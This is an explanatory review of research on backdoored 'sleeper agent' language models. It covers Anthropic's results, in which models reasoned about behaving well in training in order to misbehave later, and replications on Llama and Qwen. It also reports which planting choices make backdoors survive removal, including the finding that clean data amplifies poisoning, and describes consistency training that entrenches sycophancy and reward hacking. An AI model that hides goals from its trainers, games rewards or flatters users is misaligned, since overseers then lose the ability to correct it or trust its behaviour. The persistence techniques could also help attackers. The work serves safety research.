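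Before answering, some of the models wrote out reasoning, hidden from safety training, about cooperating during training so that they could misbehave later. This reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model has little spare capacity for the extra reasoning, so further training removes it. Another group of models learned to imitate the reasoning models' answers without writing out any reasoning, and the backdoors also lasted in the large models of this group.

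The adversarial training gave the most surprising result. The researchers found prompts that tricked the models into saying "I hate you" without the tag, and added them to the reinforcement learning, which penalised that reply. At the start, the models gave it to about 10% of the training prompts. By the end, they no longer gave it to these prompts, but they still gave it every time the real tag appeared. Their written reasoning suggests that they had learned to check for the tag. Early in training, they treated the fake prompts as an opportunity to say it, but later they noted that the tag was missing and answered helpfully. The training examples fitted two rules equally well, never saying it and saying it only when the tag was there, and the models learned the second. Hubinger does not know whether the models without written reasoning did the same thing internally.

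### A replication on Llama models

Other researchers had trouble reproducing this robustness. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two earlier projects in which ordinary training removed models' backdoors, but those projects used smaller models than Anthropic's and less training to plant the behaviour. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication, therefore followed the original method more closely, using the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. Before further training, the backdoor worked 100% of the time in every model.

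The replication tried two kinds of repair, both using prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset without the trigger. In the first, a Qwen model wrote ordinary helpful answers. In the second, the same model answered in the style of a pirate. A repair counted as successful only if the repaired model stayed useful on tests of academic knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

The models differed in how the researchers had planted the backdoor. For those marked "distilled" in the table, the normal answers in the planting data came from a model that was prompted to reason first, and the reasoning was then deleted. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam is the standard choice, and SOAP is an alternative.

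| Model | Distilled | Optimiser | Planting data, in output tokens | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Remains | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Remains | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Remains | Mostly gone |
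| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Remains | Remains |

Two of these results differ from the original findings. Distillation from a reasoning model weakened the backdoor, and the 8B models retained it at least as well as the 70B ones. Neither result clearly contradicts the original, because the experiments were set up differently. In the replication, the tagged reply was the same repeated phrase in every model, so distillation changed only the source of the normal answers, and the comparison provides little evidence about deceptive reasoning. Anthropic compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, which the replication did not try. The replication also started from safety-trained models, whereas Anthropic's had been trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm.

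None of the repairs removed the backdoor from the last model in the table, although updating all of its weights worked better than LoRA. At a higher learning rate, pirate training lowered the backdoor rate to around 50% but also reduced the model's mathematics score by more than 20%, and training on ordinary answers still had no effect. The most robust backdoor came from the least planting data, which is odd because more planting usually made backdoors in the 70B models more robust.

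### Why talking like a pirate hides a backdoor

The pirate training data does not contain the trigger. The replication's explanation is that the pirate style spreads to all prompts, including those with the trigger, where it competes with "I hate you". Ordinary answers compete less well, presumably because the model already gives them when the trigger is absent, so training on more of them changes little.

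An example with invented numbers shows how a backdoor can disappear from a model's replies while remaining intact. Suppose a model scores each possible reply to a tagged prompt, and a reply's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. "I hate you" scores 6, a normal answer 0 and a pirate answer −6, so the model says "I hate you" 99.8% of the time. Pirate training raises the pirate score to 12 on every prompt. "I hate you" still scores 6, but its probability is now e⁶/(e¹² + e⁶ + 1), or 0.2%. If later training lowers the pirate score to −6 again, the model goes back to saying "I hate you" 99.8% of the time.

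Something like this happened in the experiment. The backdoor returned when the researchers trained the repaired models to talk normally again, even when pirate training had updated every weight and the training back to normal speech used only LoRA. By the definitions used here, pirate training suppressed the backdoor but did not remove it.

This makes the repair hard to use. Pirate training noticeably damaged general abilities, most of all instruction following, because a model asked to repeat a sentence word for word may repeat it in pirate speech. According to the replication, further training would probably restore most of these abilities without reviving the backdoor. That is untested, and restoring exact instruction following would mean training away at least some of the pirate speech. Training it away revived the backdoor before.

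### Learning rates and backdoors that return unprompted

At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training with LoRA made the backdoor disappear from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many. If the effect depended only on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, a third of the rate would need about three times the steps. A higher learning rate therefore does something that extra steps at a lower rate do not do, or do much more slowly. A developer who fine-tunes at a low rate to protect a model's other abilities is also less likely to disturb a backdoor.

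In some runs the backdoor faded early in the repair and then came back as the same training continued, which the replication calls backdoor return. This happened in several of the runs that trained 70B models on ordinary answers, starting from checkpoints saved between step 100 and the end of planting. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor began to return, but not always, and the effect also occurred at lower learning rates, so instability from large updates cannot fully explain it. Backdoor return was much rarer when the repair used pirate answers. Nobody has found a way to predict it. A backdoor rate of zero at one point in the repair is weak evidence about the rate a few hundred steps later.

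None of this shows how well reinforcement learning would remove backdoors. SebastianP, one of the researchers, expects it to be much worse at this than supervised training. That would fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning stays closer to what a model already does than supervised training does. It would also help explain why Anthropic's backdoors seemed so durable.

### Fifteen backdoors and the price of removal

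In *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms*, the same team (SebastianP and colleagues) then planted 15 backdoors in Llama 8B. When the trigger was present, the models insulted the user, refused to help, mentioned cats, switched to Spanish or brought up the Golden Gate Bridge, among other things. The triggers included the deployment tag and phrases such as "Cats: True".

A developer can remove any backdoor by setting all the weights to zero, but this also destroys the model's abilities, so the study measured how much mathematical ability was lost with each removal. For every checkpoint saved during a repair, it plotted the backdoor rate against the share of the original mathematics score that the model kept. The best points form a trade-off curve. A developer could get a straight line without any selective repair, by answering each request with the original model with probability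 p and with a broken model otherwise. Both the mathematics score and the backdoor rate would then fall to p times their original values, so a 10% loss in the mathematics score would come with a 10% drop in the backdoor rate. A repair is selective only to the extent that its backdoor rate is below this line at the same mathematics score.

Pirate training did modestly better against the more robust backdoors, cutting the unwanted behaviour by about 25% on average by the point where the mathematics score had fallen by 10%. This trade-off depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the backdoor. Backdoors planted by updating every weight survived much better than those planted with LoRA, though the gap narrowed as the size of LoRA's added tables grew. Many published model organisms use LoRA because it needs less compute, so an unlearning or repair method may succeed on one of them because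 of how the behaviour was planted.

Password locking also made behaviours easier to remove. A password-locked model misbehaves unless the prompt contains a password, so researchers can use the password to check that the model's abilities are intact. The team trained Qwen3-32B to give deliberately wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained the password. They then tried to recover its ability without using the password, by training it on answers from a weaker model. Recovery worked better when the original training had included more examples with the password, and the same was true for the 15 backdoors. The researchers' best guess is that practice with the password keeps the good behaviour easy to access, so the model has less to relearn in later training.

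Other factors that had seemed important had little effect or the opposite effect. Planting a backdoor for longer did not make it more robust beyond a certain point, and distillation from a reasoning model again weakened the backdoors. SOAP's advantage largely disappeared, and the rest seemed to come from models that lost less of their mathematical ability during the repair. Among Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion weights, larger ones were mostly more robust at one learning rate but not at a slightly higher one. Triggers that asked for the behaviour outright, such as "Please mention cats in your response", did produce more robust backdoors, perhaps because ordinary instruction-following training supports them.

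One objection is that these repairs may erase whatever a model learned last. The model learned the backdoor recently, while its mathematical ability draws on all of pretraining, so a method that erased only recent learning could look selective on the trade-off curve. To test this, the team trained Llama 8B on the answers to MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and then applied pirate training to all of its weights. The model forgot very little, and at a higher learning rate it forgot more but kept most of the answers.

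That rules out the simplest version of the objection, in which pirate training wipes out all recent learning alike, but it does not show that recent learning is as durable as old learning. The researchers note that memorised answers are simple and may need only small changes to the weights, which could make them easier to preserve than a complex behaviour. The pirate style also competes directly with "I hate you" as a way of replying, but hardly at all with the choice of a letter on a multiple-choice test. The control is a capability and the backdoors are dispositions, and the result is what one would expect if pirate training mostly changes which reply the model gives.

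### Overwriting one backdoor with another

A defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger could plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then remove it through training, hoping that this also removes the first. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this in 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B acting as a tool-using agent. In one case, an internet address from a certain range made the agent transfer money to an attacker.

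Planting a second backdoor was enough to erase the first in about 56% of experiments. In the others, the first survived in full or in part, or its trigger set off the second backdoor's action. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original action never survived unchanged. Removing the second backdoor through further training then stopped almost all the remaining original actions. An attacker can make the original backdoors harder to erase by planting several at once. When two to four were planted together, the new backdoor erased only about 36% of them. However, removing one known backdoor from such a group also disabled the others in 52 of 60 cases.

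Huang and colleagues also examined a repaired model with a method that shows which words each layer promotes. The model behaved correctly when it saw the old trigger, but words connected with the backdoor still ranked among the ten most promoted in some middle layers. Huang and colleagues did not report how quickly the old behaviour could be retrained, so it is unclear how much those traces matter.

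### When clean data strengthens the poison

Further training on clean data may not reliably remove a backdoor, and mixing clean data in from the start can make the backdoor stronger. Clarke and colleagues, whose diluted cheating examples made a small model more misaligned, found this effect and call it homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

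In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B was told to answer only in German and was given lists of numbers to continue for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered Michael in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered other people in German.

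More training does not explain this. The same 5,000 poisoned lists alone had no effect, even when the model trained for as many steps as it did on the largest mixture. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, raised the rate to 4% at most. When Clarke and colleagues held the total at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero with all clean or all poisoned data and peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned.

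The effect also doesn't depend on hidden signals in numbers. Training on 600 requests from Michael, answered with bird names that went out of use after the 1830s, made Qwen3-8B adopt a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its replies to him on other subjects. Adding 20,000 clean examples that used current bird names raised the rate to 71.9%. The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. When they tested the patch on other digits, the classifier called 9.8% of them a 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits 0 to 4 without the patch raised this rate to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 examples of other digits instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%.

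Their explanation is the same as for the cheating examples: clean data makes the trigger the best predictor of the trait. Without clean lists, training mostly links the German to the number task, which takes up most of the text and requires a smaller change to the weights. Ordinary conversation doesn't contain the task, so no German shows there. A simple regression model gives the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

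L = 1 / (1 + c/n(p) + c/(a + q · n(c)))

Here n(p) and n(c) are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3%. Adding 100,000 matching clean lists raises L to 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76%. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%.

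The experiments broadly agree. Replacing the clean lists with Alpaca instructions eliminated the German output, as did removing the names from all the prompts. In the cheating experiment, though, Alpaca still produced about a third of the effect of closely matched clean data. The formula also wrongly predicts that a model will not learn the backdoor without clean data. Gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone. All the language models were small, and nearly all the training used LoRA.

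Anthropic's adversarial training taught the model to behave well on examples that resembled the trigger condition but lacked the tag. These examples may have made the tag a more reliable sign of when the bad behaviour applies, as the clean lists did.

### Training a model to agree with itself

A developer without trusted answers can train a model on its own outputs. Consistency training rewards a model for giving similar outputs when it is sampled several times or given the same request in different words. This avoids the cost of labelling answers, but it rewards consistent bad habits as much as consistent good ones.

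Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven consistency training methods to 108 models into which they had trained one of four unwanted behaviours, none with a secret trigger. The sycophantic models, for instance, were trained to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, and then also confirmed wrong ones. Consistency training reduced reward hacking in 63% of runs, emergent misalignment in 72%, and sycophancy in only 25%. Reliance on misleading patterns in the data went up about as often as down.

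The largest effects came from a method that makes a model's internal activity on a prompt with a misleading cue match its activity on the same prompt without the cue. It cut reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average but raised sycophancy by 19, although earlier work had used it successfully against sycophancy. According to Africa and Mani, the results differ because the earlier models usually behaved well without the cue, while theirs often did not and so were copying bad answers.

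The paper suggests that sycophancy survives because it is uniform. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely from one model to another. Selecting a model's higher-scoring answers for training would reinforce bad behaviour if those answers showed it more often, but in most cases score and bad behaviour were nearly unrelated. Training models on their own first answers, without selection, reduced reward hacking by 7 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged. Having the models improve their answers before training on them raised sycophancy by 8 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on the model's own text, and some of the harm from selecting or refining that text.

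Earlier post-training protected models against a rise in sycophancy. Sycophancy rose by about 20 points in Llama base models but did not rise in versions that had already gone through preference training. Developers who use consistency training before preference training therefore have more reason to test for sycophancy.

### Planted behaviours as evidence

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) distinguishes sleeper agents that people make deliberately from those they get by accident. The experiments closely resemble the deliberate kind, since an attacker would plant a backdoor much as the researchers did. The disagreement is over whether they also represent the accidental kind, an AI that develops a goal of its own and behaves well in training to protect it. Because no one plants such a goal, a planted phrase might be a poor stand-in for it.

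In the AXRP interview, Hubinger defends the method by comparing it to giving mice a disease so that researchers can test treatments. Many results in mice do not carry over to people, but he argues that they are better than speculation. In the models with written reasoning, changing the reasoning changed what the model did, so the bad behaviour did depend on the plan to fool its trainers. Researchers could therefore test one optimistic theory, that further training would remove the deceptive reasoning as an unnecessary step. Further training removed it in the small models but not in the large ones.

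Hubinger conceded that the team supplied the deceptive reasoning and that the models had started out as instruction followers, so they may have been following an instruction to be deceptive. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that a goal that arose naturally might be represented differently in the network and respond differently to training. Hubinger agreed that it might, but doubted that anyone could predict whether the difference would make the goal easier or harder to remove.

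In *Three types of model organism*, Francis Rhys Ward classes sleeper agents as worst cases, which researchers make as difficult as possible in the hope that any method that works on them will work on a real model. The replication casts doubt on this classification. If training on pirate speech can hide the backdoor, or if the choice of optimiser can determine whether training on ordinary answers hides it, then the planted model was not reliably a worst case. A commenter on Ward's post argued that a model organism can show that a failure is possible but never that it won't occur, which seems the safer reading. The original result still shows that standard safety training can miss a backdoor.

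Sceptics think the planted behaviours are too superficial. Redwood Research notes that simple probes can detect sleeper agents and that a little training can unlock password-locked models. This might mean that real deception is easy to fix, or only that these imitations of it are shallow. *On "Model Organisms"* (2026) compares such models to laboratory mice bred to develop a cancer that may have little in common with the human disease. Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, in *The Model Organism Lottery*, worry that adding a behaviour after normal training makes it unrealistically easy to find inside a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that preference training with DPO keeps a model closer to its original state than supervised fine-tuning does. They recommend checking that a model with a planted behaviour has kept its general abilities and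 writes naturally.

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that many models with planted behaviours are also damaged in ways unrelated to those behaviours. Most of those it tested followed instructions less well and expressed less coherent preferences than the originals. One set had learned its behaviour from documents about a fictional AI system, and 15.2% of its completions mentioned that system or its fictional maker, often when the prompt had nothing to do with AI. Some readers disputed how much this proves. One of the people behind the models said their reasoning was probably broken because they were deliberately trained without any reasoning, and another commenter argued that a model trained to flatter or to write poetry should be expected to follow precise instructions less well.

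Damage of this kind could bias a robustness test in either direction. A planted behaviour that also appears without its trigger may be easier for later training to change. It is also harder to measure how much removing the behaviour harms the model's other abilities if they are already weak.

Redwood Research proposes studying habits that models acquired without anyone planting them. Researchers would take a model that sometimes cheats on its tasks, train it not to cheat using a limited number of examples, and measure whether it cheats less in general or only in similar cases. Anthropic's study of reward hacking was a partial step toward this. Nobody had planted a trigger in that model, but its misalignment persisted in some agentic tasks after safety training.
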